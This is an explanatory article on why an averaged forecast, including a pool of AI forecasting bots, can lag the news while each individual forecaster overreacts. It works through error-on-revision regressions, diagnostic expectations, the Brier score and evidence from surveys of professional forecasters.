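# Why an average of AI forecasters can lag the news even when each one overreacts

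## What it means for a forecast to overreact or lag

A forecast is a numerical prediction, such as an estimate of next quarter's car sales or the probability that a bill will pass. Forecasters overreact when they change a forecast by more than new evidence justifies, and they underreact, or lag, when they change it by less. Economists have long studied both errors in surveys of professional forecasters. These errors now matter for language models too, because companies and researchers run many of them to predict events and average their answers. The average can lag even when every model overreacts.

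Suppose a carmaker sells in two regions, north and south, and everyone expects it to sell 100,000 cars next quarter. Anna sees only the northern order book, and Ben sees only the southern one. Each book is strong enough to add 2,000 cars to its region's sales but gives no information about the other region, so Anna and Ben should each raise their forecast to 102,000. Both overreact and forecast 103,000, so their average is also 103,000. But the two order books together add 4,000 cars, and the company sells 104,000. Each forecast is 1,000 too high given what that analyst saw, but the average is 1,000 below actual sales. With four regions, four analysts and four equally strong order books, the average would still be 103,000, while sales would reach 108,000.

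Whether a forecast has moved too far therefore depends on whose evidence we judge it against. Anna overreacts to her own order book, but the average underreacts to both books together, because averaging two people's forecasts does not fully combine what they know.

### Revisions, errors and the slope between them

Both analysts forecast a fixed target, meaning one quantity at one date. A forecast of inflation over the next twelve months made in March and another made in June cover different periods, so the gap between them does not measure a change of mind. For a fixed target, the forecast revision is the new forecast minus the earlier one. The forecast error is the outcome minus the forecast, so a positive error means that the forecast was too low. A pool is a group of people or programs whose forecasts are combined, and the consensus is the average (sometimes the median) of those forecasts,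 whether or not the members agree. Evidence is private if it reaches only one member, like Anna's order book, and shared if it reaches all or most of them.

One quarter cannot expose Anna's habit. In the case above her error was positive, so she looks too cautious if anything. Her overreaction shows only over many quarters in which the other region sometimes does well and sometimes badly. Suppose that everyone starts from 100,000 each time, that each region's orders come in 2,000 above or below expectations, and that both analysts always move by 3,000. The four possible combinations look like this, in thousands of cars:

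| Northern orders | Southern orders | Sales | Anna's revision | Anna's error | Consensus revision | Consensus error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | +2 | 104 | +3 | +1 | +3 | +1 |
| +2 | −2 | 100 | +3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | +2 | 100 | −3 | +3 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | −2 | 96 | −3 | −1 | −3 | −1 |

When Anna revises up by 3, her error is +1 in one quarter and −3 in another, an average of −1. When she revises down by 3, her error averages +1. On average, her errors have the opposite sign from her revisions, which means she overreacts. The consensus errors have the same sign as the consensus revisions. Sales end up further in the direction the average has just moved, which means the consensus lags.

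An error-on-revision regression puts a number on this. It fits a straight line through the pairs,

error = a + b × revision + remainder,

and the slope b is what matters. Anna's four points give a slope of −1/3, and Ben's give the same. The slope computed from a forecaster's own errors and revisions is the individual coefficient. The four consensus points give +1/3, and that slope is the consensus coefficient. A negative slope indicates overreaction and a positive one underreaction. The method does not require anyone to know what the news was, since the revision itself stands in for the news. Records of old forecasts and of outcomes are enough.

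### The full-information benchmark

If Anna and Ben both saw both order books and used them correctly, the slope would be zero. Their revisions would be +4, 0, 0 and −4, and their errors would be zero in every quarter. In real life a strike or a storm would still push sales off the forecast, but as often after an upward revision as after a downward one. If sales regularly exceeded the forecast after upward revisions, a forecaster with all the evidence could notice the pattern and revise by a little more next time, until it disappeared. Economists call this benchmark full-information rational expectations. It assumes that everybody has all the evidence and that everybody uses it correctly, so a slope other than zero means that at least one of these assumptions fails.

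The test comes from *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process* by Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), who applied it to American and international data on professional forecasters and other groups. They found widespread signs of what they call information rigidity, the tendency of an average forecast to reflect news only partly at first. This tendency appears in the regression as a positive consensus coefficient.

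They rejected the first assumption, that forecasters have full information, and kept the second, that they are rational. The carmaker example shows why that was reasonable. Suppose Anna and Ben don't overreact, and move by 2 instead of 3. After an upward revision, Anna's error is now +2 in one quarter and −2 in the other, so her revision predicts nothing and her individual coefficient is zero. The consensus revisions become +2, 0, 0 and −2, and the consensus errors are the same, which gives a slope of 1. The average lags badly even though neither forecaster has made a mistake. Anna could have corrected the error only if she had known how far the average would move, and she could not know that without Ben's order book. A positive consensus coefficient is therefore what we should expect from sensible people with limited information, and taken alone it is not evidence of irrationality.

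A positive slope for the consensus is no evidence of rationality either, since the overexcited Anna and Ben also produced one. Only individual forecasts can show whether forecasters are rational or overreacting. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020), in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, ran the regression on both individual and consensus forecasts and found that individuals typically overreact while the consensus typically underreacts. This pattern may change over time. *Do Professional Forecasters Make the Same Systematic Forecast Errors Over Time?*, a post about joint work with the economist Roman Frydman, concludes that they do not. If that is right, a slope estimated over several decades may not describe any one decade well.

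### What an AI forecaster does

An AI forecaster is a language model that receives a question, searches for evidence and returns a number or a probability. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, describes the usual design as a general model such as ChatGPT or Claude inside a "scaffold", a program that takes it through a long research process with prompts and tools. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) uses a broader definition that includes any system in which a language model contributes to a prediction that can later be scored. It also notes that language models have no proven edge over specialised statistical models in extending a series of numbers. In one experiment, researchers removed the language model from several such systems, and accuracy stayed the same or improved. In an agentic system, a language model adds the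 ability to look for evidence and revise the forecast in several steps.

The forecasting platform Metaculus, which runs tournaments for bots, has published the prompt that its own bots use for yes-or-no questions. The prompt contains the question, some background, the exact criteria for a yes, a news summary from a search service and the date. The model must write down how much time remains, what happens if nothing changes, one scenario that ends in a no and one that ends in a yes, and then finish with a probability. The prompt also includes the advice that "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome", which presumably makes revisions smaller.

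Stronger systems do more research. GreeneiBot2, which won the spring 2026 Metaculus bot tournament, runs several searches in parallel and combines the results of repeated runs, according to its maker. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes how Cassi AI's system generates sub-questions and search queries, then filters the results for relevance and recency. Several models forecast from that material, and another model uses their reasoning to produce the final forecast.

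Operators seldom rely on a single answer. The same model gives somewhat different numbers each time it runs on the same prompt and evidence, and averaging cancels much of this sampling noise. Different models also make different mistakes, and separate searches can find different documents. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) lists several earlier designs, including one that collected nine forecasts per question, from three models under three styles of prompt, and compared several ways of merging them. Another, the AIA Forecaster of 2025, has a supervising agent that reconciles conflicting forecasts of the same event.

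There is good evidence that pooling helps. In 2024 Schoenegger and colleagues found that twelve language models together were statistically indistinguishable from a crowd of 925 people. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats this result as a machine version of the wisdom of crowds. In spring 2026 Metaculus compared bots with a team of ten professional human forecasters, on a scale where zero means equal accuracy and negative scores mean the people did better. The best single bot scored −4.51, and teams of two to ten bots scored around −2, though the differences among these small teams were mostly noise. Larger teams did worse. In the summer tournament the ten best bots scored −0.26 as a team, while a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 (Wilson, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, 2026). Weak members make a pool less accurate, but the lag in the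 carmaker case is a different problem, because both analysts had good evidence and the average wasted some of it.

### The Brier score

Anyone who compares forecasters needs a measure of accuracy, and for yes-or-no questions the usual one is the Brier score, which the meteorological literature owes to a paper by Brier from 1950. It counts the outcome as 1 if the event happens and as 0 if it does not, takes the difference between the probability and the outcome, squares it, and averages the squares over all questions:

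Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (probability − outcome)²

A Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect score is 0, the worst possible is 1, and someone who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25. In the 2026 US Senate race in Iowa, the forecasters of the firm Good Judgment gave the Democrat Josh Turek a 52% chance, and the betting market Polymarket gave him 43%. He won, so Good Judgment scored 0.48² = 0.23 and Polymarket scored 0.57² = 0.32. Over 16 Senate races, Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports average scores of 0.086 for the firm's forecasters and 0.101 for the market. Those averages assume a Democratic win in Alaska, where the count was still open. A Republican win would make them 0.108 and 0.130.

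Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes in a 70% chance and reports q can expect a score of 0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q², which is smallest when q is 0.7. But scores from different sets of questions are hard to compare, because some questions are more difficult than others. ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, therefore uses an index that adjusts for difficulty. On that index, 100% is perfect and 50% corresponds to an uninformed guess, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

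The Brier score cannot replace the error-on-revision regression because it measures the size of a miss but doesn't account for the revision that led to it. If an event happens, a forecast of 60% scores 0.16 whether the forecaster moved there from 50% or from 90%. The regression works for probabilities as it does for car sales. If a forecaster goes from 30% to 50% and the event then happens, the revision is +0.20 and the error is +0.50. Because each event resolves to 0 or 1, errors on individual questions are large, and the slope is meaningful only over many questions.

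### AI forecasters against expert people

By late 2026 the best AI forecasters have only recently drawn about level with the best human ones on ordinary questions. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer* gives Brier scores from 2024 on a continuously updated benchmark: 0.096 for superforecasters (people with an outstanding forecasting record), 0.121 for the general public and between 0.122 and 0.136 for leading language models. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) reports that in spring 2026 superforecasters still scored about 0.039 on one class of ForecastBench questions, against 0.059 for the best AI. Good Judgment sells the services of superforecasters, so it has an interest in the comparison, but its figures fit the trend.

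ForecastBench has dataset questions, which come automatically from statistical series such as share prices, and market questions, which come from prediction platforms. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems had probably reached parity with superforecasters. Cassi's system led the overall table and, on market questions, became the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median. A test of whether it was as accurate as the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, and the entries of xAI and Google DeepMind gave values between 0.14 and 0.16, none of which is low enough to reject equal accuracy. On an early table of dataset questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters. The institute said the main weakness of the comparison is that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and the human side is a statistical extrapolation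 that becomes less reliable with time.

*The copier line*, a critique from August 2026, reports that 442 of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench scored worse than the market price they had seen, and that none demonstrably beat it. A forecaster could do fairly well on such questions by repeating the price. If every member of a pool sees the same price, that price is shared evidence, and an average of many near-copies of it contains little else.

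Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots, so the bots can't copy them, but they have still narrowed the gap. The team of the ten best bots scored −20.03 against the professionals in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in the summer season, which Wilson reported on 1 December 2026. The summer gap is far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). Individual professionals still held the top four places on the combined leaderboard and six of the top ten, down from nine of ten the season before. In the separate Metaculus Cup, a bot was in first place on 20 August. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), the forecaster Robert de Neufville took back his claim of a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people.

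Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports from conversations with experts that AI forecasters probably still trail the best people on conditional questions, such as how the chance of a stock market crash would change if a given party won an election. Both the top human forecasters and the top AI forecasters have underestimated progress in AI every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance to AI solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics within the year. These repeated underestimates could mean that forecasters lag the news, but they could also come from starting estimates that were too low.

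## Why the average can lag when every member overreacts

In the carmaker example, Anna's and Ben's order books together gave the whole truth. Real evidence is noisier and most pools have more than two members, so a slightly richer model allows for both. Its results follow from its assumptions by algebra, so they show what can happen in a pool but do not measure any existing one.

### One update from a common starting point

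All members begin with the same forecast, the common prior, which for convenience is zero. The quantity then changes by an unknown amount x. Over many questions x averages zero and has a variance of 1 (variance is the average squared distance from the mean). No member sees x itself. Member i sees a private signal,

s_i = x + e_i,

where the noise e_i has a variance of 1.5 and is independent of x and of every other member's noise. Both x and the noise follow the bell-shaped normal distribution. The signal could be a small poll or a conversation with one supplier, something that is right on average but often far off in a single case.

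A member has to decide how much weight to give its signal. Signals have a total variance of 2.5, of which 1 comes from real change and 1.5 from noise. The correct gain, K, is the share of a signal that is real on average, which is 1/2.5 = 0.4. A member with a signal of +2 should therefore forecast +0.8. Any other gain increases the average squared error, which is 0.60 with a gain of 0.4 and 0.70 with a gain of 0.6.

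Suppose every member overreacts by a fraction θ (theta), using a gain of (1 + θ)K instead of K. With θ = 0.5, the gain is 0.6, and the member with the signal of +2 forecasts +1.2. Bordalo and colleagues estimated an average θ close to 0.5 for professional economic forecasters.

### The slope for one member

Since everyone starts from zero, a member's revision equals its new forecast, 0.6s_i, and its error is x − 0.6s_i. The slope of the error-on-revision regression is the covariance of the error and the revision divided by the variance of the revision. The revision's covariance with x is 0.6, and its variance is 0.6² × 2.5 = 0.9. Because the error is x minus the revision, the covariance of the error and the revision is 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3, and the slope is −0.3/0.9 ≈ −0.33.

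The same steps with letters in place of numbers give

individual coefficient = 1/(1 + θ) − 1 = −θ/(1 + θ).

The noise variance cancels out, so in this model the slope depends only on θ. Anna's slope in the carmaker table was also −1/3, because she moved 50% further than she should have. A slope of −0.2 would mean θ = 0.25, and −0.5 would mean θ = 1. θ is harder to infer from real forecasts, partly because random scatter in the reported numbers also pushes the slope below zero.

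### The slope for the average

In a very large pool the noise in the signals cancels, and the average signal is x itself. Every member passes on 0.6 of its own signal, so the average forecast moves by 0.6x. The outcome is x, which leaves an error of 0.4x. Error and revision always have the same sign, and the slope is 0.4/0.6 = +0.67. The general formula is

consensus coefficient = 1/((1 + θ)K) − 1.

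With normally distributed signals, the median member of a large pool also forecasts 0.6x, so the result holds for the median as well as the average.

The change of sign is easier to see when a single member and the whole pool make the same revision. Suppose one member receives a signal of +2 and revises its forecast by +1.2. After signals of +2, the true change averages only +0.8, so the member's revision is too large by 0.4 on average. Now suppose the average forecast of a pool of hundreds of members also moves by +1.2, because their average signal was +2. The noise in the individual signals cancels out in the average, so the true change is +2 and the pool's revision is too small by 0.8.

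Overreaction makes the lag smaller in this model. If every member used the correct gain of 0.4, the average would move by only 0.4x and the consensus coefficient would be 1/0.4 − 1 = 1.5. The members' overreaction lowers it to 0.67. They would have to overreact much more to remove the lag, because the average of a large pool is right only when each member moves its forecast by the full amount of its signal, which requires (1 + θ) × 0.4 = 1, or θ = 1.5. If θ is higher than that, the average overreacts too.

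### How many members it takes

Most pools are not very large, and in a small one some noise survives the averaging. With N members the noise in the average signal has a variance of 1.5/N, and the consensus coefficient becomes

1/((1 + θ)K(1 + 1.5/N)) − 1.

The table gives its value for several pool sizes. The third column shows N/(N + 1.5), the share of the average signal that a single forecaster would correctly pass on if it could see all N signals. The average forecast ought to pass on the same share, but it passes on 0.6 at every size because each member passes on 0.6 of its own signal.

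| Members (N) | Noise variance in the average signal | Correct share with all N signals | Consensus coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 0.40 | −0.33 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.57 | −0.05 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.67 | +0.11 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.77 | +0.28 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.87 | +0.45 |
| 20 | 0.075 | 0.93 | +0.55 |
| Very large | 0 | 1.00 | +0.67 |

The average of two members still overreacts very slightly, and the average of three already lags. With ten members, the slope has moved more than three-quarters of the way from −0.33 to its limit.

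As the pool grows, averaging cancels the noise that made each reaction excessive. A gain of 0.6 is too high for a single signal that is mostly noise, but too low for the average of ten signals, which is mostly real change. Also, as in the carmaker example, no member reacts to the evidence that the others hold.

Each member's error has a covariance of −0.30 with its own revision, as calculated above. Its covariance with any other member's revision is 0.6 − 0.6² = +0.24, because the two have x in common but their noise is unrelated. In a pool of two, the negative term of 0.30 outweighs the single positive term of 0.24. In a pool of three, each member has two positive terms totaling 0.48, which outweigh the negative one. In a pool of twenty, each member has nineteen positive terms.

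The positive terms have a counterpart in survey data. Angeletos, Huo and Sastry (2020), in *Imperfect Macroeconomic Expectations*, report that one forecaster's revisions help predict other forecasters' errors, which they take as direct evidence of private information. If all forecasters had the same information and misused it in the same way, another forecaster's revision would not help predict a forecaster's error beyond what their own revision already predicts.

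The pool size at which the coefficient changes sign depends on θ. With θ = 1, each member uses a gain of 0.8, a pool of six has a coefficient of exactly zero, and it takes seven members to produce a lag. The threshold also depends on every member's noise being independent. Errors that members share, for instance because they read the same misleading article, do not cancel, and they make a pool of twenty behave like a much smaller one. Some averages lag instead because part of the pool has not updated since the news came out.

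### A target that keeps moving

Many real targets don't change once and then stand still. Forecasters of unemployment or interest rates revise every quarter, and last quarter's evidence is still partly useful. Bordalo and colleagues worked out the result for this setting. Their target is a hidden state that follows the rule

x_t = ρx_{t−1} + u_t.

The number ρ (rho) is the persistence of the state. If ρ is 0.9, 90% of this quarter's departure from normal carries over into the next. The term u_t is the new shock added each period. Forecasters can't observe the state directly, but instead each receives a private signal every period, equal to the current state plus independent noise with variance σ².

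The correct way to track such a state is the Kalman filter, a standard method for following something through noisy measurements. The forecaster multiplies its last estimate by ρ to carry it forward. It then compares the new signal with that figure, and the difference is the surprise. It adds a fraction K of the surprise to the carried-forward estimate, where

K = Σ/(Σ + σ²).

Here Σ (capital sigma) is the prior variance, which measures how uncertain the forecaster is about the state just before the signal arrives. After enough periods, Σ settles at a constant. To forecast h periods ahead, the forecaster multiplies its estimate by ρʰ. In the one-update model, Σ was 1 and σ² was 1.5, which gave the 0.4 used there.

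The forecasters of Bordalo and colleagues use the same filter with a larger gain:

new estimate = carried-forward estimate + (1 + θ) × K × surprise.

The carried-forward estimate in this equation is the one that the correct filter would produce, without last period's exaggeration. Each overreaction therefore lasts for one period, and the forecaster then drops it. As a result a revision has two parts. The forecaster adds (1 + θ)K times the new surprise and takes back ρθK times the previous one. The forecast error contains −θK times the new surprise, and the rest of it is unrelated to anything that the forecaster has seen. A forecaster's surprises in different periods are uncorrelated, so only the new surprise links the error to the revision. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the individual coefficient in their Proposition 2:

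individual coefficient = −θ(1 + θ)/((1 + θ)² + θ²ρ²).

The slope is negative whenever θ is positive, and persistence brings it slightly closer to zero. With θ = 0.5, the slope is −0.33 when ρ is close to 0, −0.31 when ρ is 0.9 and −0.30 when ρ is 1. It moves toward zero because part of each revision reverses an old exaggeration, which makes revisions larger but does not help predict the next error.

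For the average of a large pool the proposition gives

consensus coefficient = (σ² − θΣ) × g,

where g is a positive number that depends on the noise, the prior variance, ρ and θ. The sign therefore depends only on the bracket. The average lags if

θ < σ²/Σ,

that is, if the overreaction is smaller than the noise variance divided by the prior variance. This is the same as saying that (1 + θ)K is below 1, so that each member still passes on less than the whole of its surprise. When signals are poor the ratio is large, and the average lags even if members overreact a great deal. When signals are very good, a small θ is enough to make the average overreact as well. With a noise variance of 0.25 and a prior variance of 1, for example, the correct gain is 0.8. Members with θ = 0.5 would then use a gain of 1.2, and in the one-update model the consensus coefficient would be 1/1.2 − 1 = −0.17.

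Setting ρ to zero recovers the simple case. Nothing carries over between periods, so every forecast of the current state starts from zero and the prior variance is the variance of the new shock. The individual coefficient reduces to −θ(1 + θ)/(1 + θ)² = −θ/(1 + θ), the formula from before. In the consensus formula, g becomes 1/((1 + θ)Σ), and the consensus coefficient is (1.5 − 0.5 × 1)/(1.5 × 1) = 0.67, also as before. Higher persistence changes little as long as the gain stays the same. If ρ is 0.9 and the noise is such that K is still 0.4, the consensus coefficient is 0.73.

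In the moving-target case, the lag wears off over time. If ρ = 0.9, K = 0.4 and θ = 0.5, and a shock of 1 hits a state that had been at its normal level, the state runs 1, 0.90, 0.81 and 0.73 over four periods. The average estimate of a large pool runs 0.60, 0.68, 0.69 and 0.67. The average never overshoots the state, and the gap falls from 0.40 to 0.22, 0.12 and 0.06 because each new signal contains some of the news that members missed the first time.

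Bordalo and colleagues assume for simplicity that all forecasters have the same θ. They show that the pattern still holds when some overreact more than others, provided enough of them overreact. The consensus coefficient then depends on a weighted average of the individual θ values.

### Outcomes that the news has made more likely

The models so far take θ as given. Bordalo and colleagues explain it with a theory called diagnostic expectations, which builds on the work of the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. People tend to judge how likely an outcome is by how typical it seems of what they have just learned. Their forecasts therefore overweight outcomes that the news has made more likely, even if those outcomes remain unlikely.

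In the theory, a forecaster takes each possible outcome and divides its correct probability after the news by the probability the forecaster would have assigned had the signal contained no surprise. This ratio measures how representative the outcome is of the news. The forecaster then multiplies the correct probability by the ratio raised to the power θ, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. When θ = 0, the beliefs are correct.

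Suppose a member of the pool receives the signal of +2 and estimates the chance that the true change is greater than 2. The correct chance is 6%, compared with 0.5% had the signal been 0. Although 6% is still small, it is about twelve times as high, so the outcome comes easily to mind, and a forecaster with θ = 0.5 puts its chance at 15%. The forecaster likewise underestimates the chance of outcomes that the news has made less likely. With normal distributions, these errors shift the whole bell curve upward, moving its centre from 0.8 to 1.2 without changing its width. This shift produces the factor (1 + θ) in the filter.

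Bordalo and colleagues call this property the kernel of truth, meaning that the forecaster reacts to real news in the right direction but too strongly. Since good and bad surprises are equally common, the forecasts are too volatile but not too high or too low on average.

### Too much faith in one's own signal

The main rival explanation is overconfidence. An overconfident member updates correctly but believes its own signal is more precise than it is. If it believes its noise variance is 0.67 when it is really 1.5, its gain is 1/(1 + 0.67) = 0.6, and it makes the same forecasts as a member with diagnostic expectations and θ = 0.5. The individual coefficient is −0.33, and the consensus coefficient of a large pool is +0.67. In the one-update model with private signals only, the two theories therefore can't be distinguished using forecasts and outcomes alone.

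A consensus regression on its own cannot distinguish overconfident members from rational ones who use the same gain. Angeletos and colleagues prove that the consensus coefficient depends on how noisy members believe their signals to be, and that the true noise affects only the individual coefficient. If members use a gain of g and judge the persistence of the target correctly, the consensus coefficient is (1 − g)/g. A large pool of rational members whose signals have a noise variance of 0.67 also uses a gain of 0.6, so its consensus coefficient is also 0.67, but its individual coefficient is zero.

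The theories make different predictions when signals are very accurate. An overconfident forecaster can at most believe that its signal is perfect, which means a gain of 1, so the average of a large pool might stop lagging but could not overreact. Under diagnostic expectations the gain can exceed 1, so the average can overreact. Bordalo and colleagues count this in their theory's favour, because the average forecast of American federal government spending does appear to overreact.

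They also differ on public information, such as an official statistic that all members can see. Suppose the release is as noisy as the private signals, with a variance of 1.5. A correct forecaster would give the release and its own signal a weight of 0.29 each. An overconfident one gives its own signal 0.47 and the release only 0.21. Although it underweights the release, its errors are uncorrelated with it, because the extra weight on the private signal exactly makes up for the missing weight on the release. After a release of +1, the true change averages +0.4, and so does the private signal, so the overconfident forecast averages 0.47 × 0.4 + 0.21 × 1 = 0.4, which is correct. Under diagnostic expectations with θ = 0.5, both weights are 50% too large, and the forecast after the same release averages 0.6, which is too high.

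Broer and Kohlhas used this difference to test the two theories in *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior*. They proved in a general version of the model that both theories produce a negative individual coefficient and a positive consensus coefficient. But forecast errors should be unrelated to public information under simple overconfidence, and should show overreaction to all of it under diagnostic expectations. Inflation forecasters matched neither prediction, because they overreacted to the previous round's average forecast and underreacted to some other public figures, such as changes in the unemployment rate.

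Broer and Kohlhas explain the mixture of over- and underreaction by adding a second kind of overconfidence, the belief that one's own information is better than other people's. Most public figures reflect what others know and do, so a forecaster who underrates the others will misread the figures. Suppose each member believes its own noise variance is 0.67 and everyone else's is 1.5. It then expects the others to pass on 0.4 of any change, but they are as overconfident as it is and pass on 0.6. If the published average moves by 0.6, the member concludes the true change was 1.5, when it was 1. This makes it overreact. But a member who thinks the average contains little information will also give it less weight, which makes it underreact.

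Which effect is larger depends on how accurate the published figure is. If its noise has a variance of 0.01, a correct forecaster would multiply the reported movement by 1.62 to estimate the true change, while the overconfident member multiplies it by 2.35. If the noise has a variance of 1, the correct factor is 0.44 and the member uses 0.34. So the theory predicts that overconfident forecasters overreact to precise public figures and underreact to noisy ones. Broer and Kohlhas found the same tendency in their data, although they compared only a few public figures.

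Under diagnostic expectations, if a larger part of the same total evidence comes from a source that every member of the pool sees, the individual coefficient should stay the same while the consensus coefficient falls. Bordalo and colleagues point out that ordinary overconfidence cannot produce this combination.

### Contests and stubborn trends

Forecasters may also exaggerate on purpose. In a contest that rewards only the most accurate entry, a forecaster gains little by giving the same answer as everyone else. Leaning slightly further towards their own signal hardly changes their chance of being right, and it leaves fewer rivals to share the prize with. Broer and Kohlhas show that this incentive leads to the same forecasts as overconfidence. But this incentive probably does not fully explain overreaction among professional forecasters, since Bordalo and colleagues found overreaction even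 in a survey that publishes its answers anonymously.

Angeletos and colleagues favour a different mistake, over-extrapolation, which means believing that a change will last longer than it does. This mistake cannot arise in the one-update model, where nothing carries over, but it can be large with a moving target. If the true persistence is 0.9, then 66% of a shock is left after four quarters. A forecaster who believes the persistence is 0.95 expects 81% to be left. Soon after the shock, when members have perhaps taken in only 40% of it, their average forecast for four quarters ahead is about 33% of the shock (40% of 81%), well below the correct 66%. Once they have learned of the whole shock, their average rises to 81%, which is too high.

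Under over-extrapolation the average first lags and then overshoots, whereas in the simple model of diagnostic expectations it only catches up. Angeletos and colleagues found the overshoot in American forecasts of unemployment and inflation, where the average error changed sign roughly four and six quarters after a typical shock, respectively. Cai (2025) also concludes in *Explaining the Macroeconomic Inertia Puzzle* that over-extrapolation is the simplest explanation for the errors in such surveys. Bordalo and colleagues can get a delayed overshoot from diagnostic expectations too, but they must also assume that forecasters update only occasionally. A single consensus coefficient mixes the early lag with the later overshoot, so it could be near zero even if the average reacts much too slowly at first and much too strongly afterwards.

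## What surveys of professional forecasters show

Two American surveys record each forecaster's answers separately, so economists can look for this pattern in real forecasts. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, part of the US central bank, runs the quarterly Survey of Professional Forecasters, which dates from 1968 and has about 40 participants. The bank publishes each answer under an ID number, so researchers can follow one person for years without learning their name. The Blue Chip survey covers about 40 large financial institutions every month and publishes their names.

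In both surveys, people forecast the current quarter and at least the next four. Someone who forecasts the December quarter in March forecasts it again in June, so researchers can calculate each person's revisions. Bordalo and colleagues collected these forecasts up to 2016 for 18 variables, including GDP, inflation, unemployment, house building and interest rates. Four variables appear in both surveys, which makes 22 series. For GDP and prices, the target is growth over the year that ends three quarters after the survey. For unemployment and interest rates, it is the level three quarters ahead. Statistical agencies often revise their figures, so the researchers used the first published figure as the outcome.

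The raw answers suggest that forecasters rely on different evidence. Depending on the series, fewer than four out of five forecasters revised in the same direction in 54% to 90% of quarters. In a typical quarter, only 2% to 5% of forecasters left their GDP forecast unchanged, and the highest share for any series was 23%. Unchanged forecasts can therefore explain only a small part of any lag in the average GDP forecast.

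### The two coefficients

The consensus coefficient is positive for 17 of the 22 series, nine of them significant at the 5% level and three more at the 10% level. Bordalo and colleagues then fitted one line through the errors and revisions of all individual forecasters together. This pooled individual coefficient is negative for 14 series, eight of them significant at the 5% level and four more at the 10% level.

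For example, nominal GDP, the value of everything the economy produces at current prices, has a consensus coefficient of +0.56 and an individual coefficient of −0.22. If the average forecast of growth rises from 4% to 5%, growth then averages about 5.6%, leaving aside the regression's constant term, so the average forecast should have risen further. If a single forecaster raises their forecast from 4% to 5%, growth averages about 4.8%, so that forecaster raised it too much. In the one-update model, these two coefficients would mean that θ is a little under 0.3 and that the average forecast at first reflects 64% of the news.

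The table gives nine of the series, all from the Survey of Professional Forecasters. An asterisk marks significance at the 5% level.

| Series | Consensus coefficient | Individual coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal GDP | +0.56* | −0.22* |
| Industrial production | +0.71* | −0.16 |
| State and local government spending | +0.63 | −0.43* |
| GDP price inflation | +1.41* | +0.18 |
| Unemployment rate | +0.82* | +0.34* |
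| Three-month Treasury rate | +0.60* | +0.27* |
| Ten-year Treasury rate | −0.02 | −0.19 |
| Top-rated (AAA) corporate bond rate | −0.01 | −0.22* |
| Federal government spending | −0.43 | −0.59* |

A lagging average and overreacting members occur together in the same series less often than the two totals suggest. Only nine of the 22 series have a positive consensus coefficient and a negative individual one, and both coefficients are significant at the 10% level in only four: nominal GDP, real GDP, industrial production, and state and local government spending. In all 22 series, however, the consensus coefficient is higher than the individual one. The model predicts this gap whenever members have private evidence, whether or not they overreact.

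Pooling forecasters in one regression can hide some overreaction. A habitual optimist tends to forecast too high and usually revises down when the news disappoints, so the errors and revisions are both negative. For a pessimist, both tend to be positive. Mixing the two groups therefore pushes the slope up. When Bordalo and colleagues allowed each forecaster a different average error, the individual coefficient became negative for 16 series, 12 of them significant at the 5% level. In separate regressions for each person, 20% to 30% of forecasters had a significantly negative slope for most variables, and about 5% had a significantly positive one. The rest had no significant slope, which is unsurprising when half the participants stay for 16 quarters or fewer.

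### How strong the overreaction is

Bordalo and colleagues estimated θ in three ways. First, for each series, they chose the θ and noise level that made the errors and revisions of simulated forecasts vary as much as those of real forecasts. The estimates of θ averaged 0.59. This method does not use the error-on-revision slopes, so it is a partly independent check, although it did not allow θ to be negative.

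They next calculated θ from the individual coefficients and got an average of 0.42. That average depends heavily on the estimate for federal government spending, which is 5.46, with a confidence interval from −3.4 to 27.9. The other 21 estimates average only about 0.15, and eight of them are negative. Finally, they found that a single θ of 0.5 fits all the series best. Their summary that forecasters react about 50% too strongly is therefore a fair account of the fitted models, but the individual coefficients alone suggest a milder overreaction in a typical series.

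Individual forecasters overreact less when a series is more persistent, as the moving-target model implies. The correlation between a series' persistence and its individual coefficient is 0.49. With the same θ for every series, differences in persistence and noise account for about a third of the variation in both coefficients across series.

### Where the pattern fails

Individual forecasters underreact when they forecast unemployment and short-term interest rates. After one forecaster raises an unemployment forecast by one percentage point, unemployment averages 0.34 points above the new forecast. The individual coefficients for the three-month Treasury rate and the Federal Reserve's main policy rate lie between +0.20 and +0.27. The basic model cannot produce these positive coefficients with any positive θ.

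Bordalo and colleagues reply that these variables do not simply fade back to normal after a shock. In a recession, unemployment climbs for several quarters before it falls. Forecasters could exaggerate both the climb and the later fall, and these would partly cancel in a single slope. To separate them, the researchers compared errors in forecasts for three quarters ahead with revisions to forecasts for the two nearer quarters. Three-quarter forecasts tended to be too high after an upward revision for two quarters ahead, which fits an exaggerated climb, and too low after an upward revision for the next quarter, which fits an exaggerated fall. By this test, forecasters overreact even on unemployment and short-term rates.

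That makes the theory fit these series, but it requires a more complicated model, and Bordalo and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully explained individual underreaction. They suspect that it depends on how far ahead people are forecasting. Analysts underreact when they forecast a company's earnings for the next year, but overreact when they forecast its growth over three to five years.

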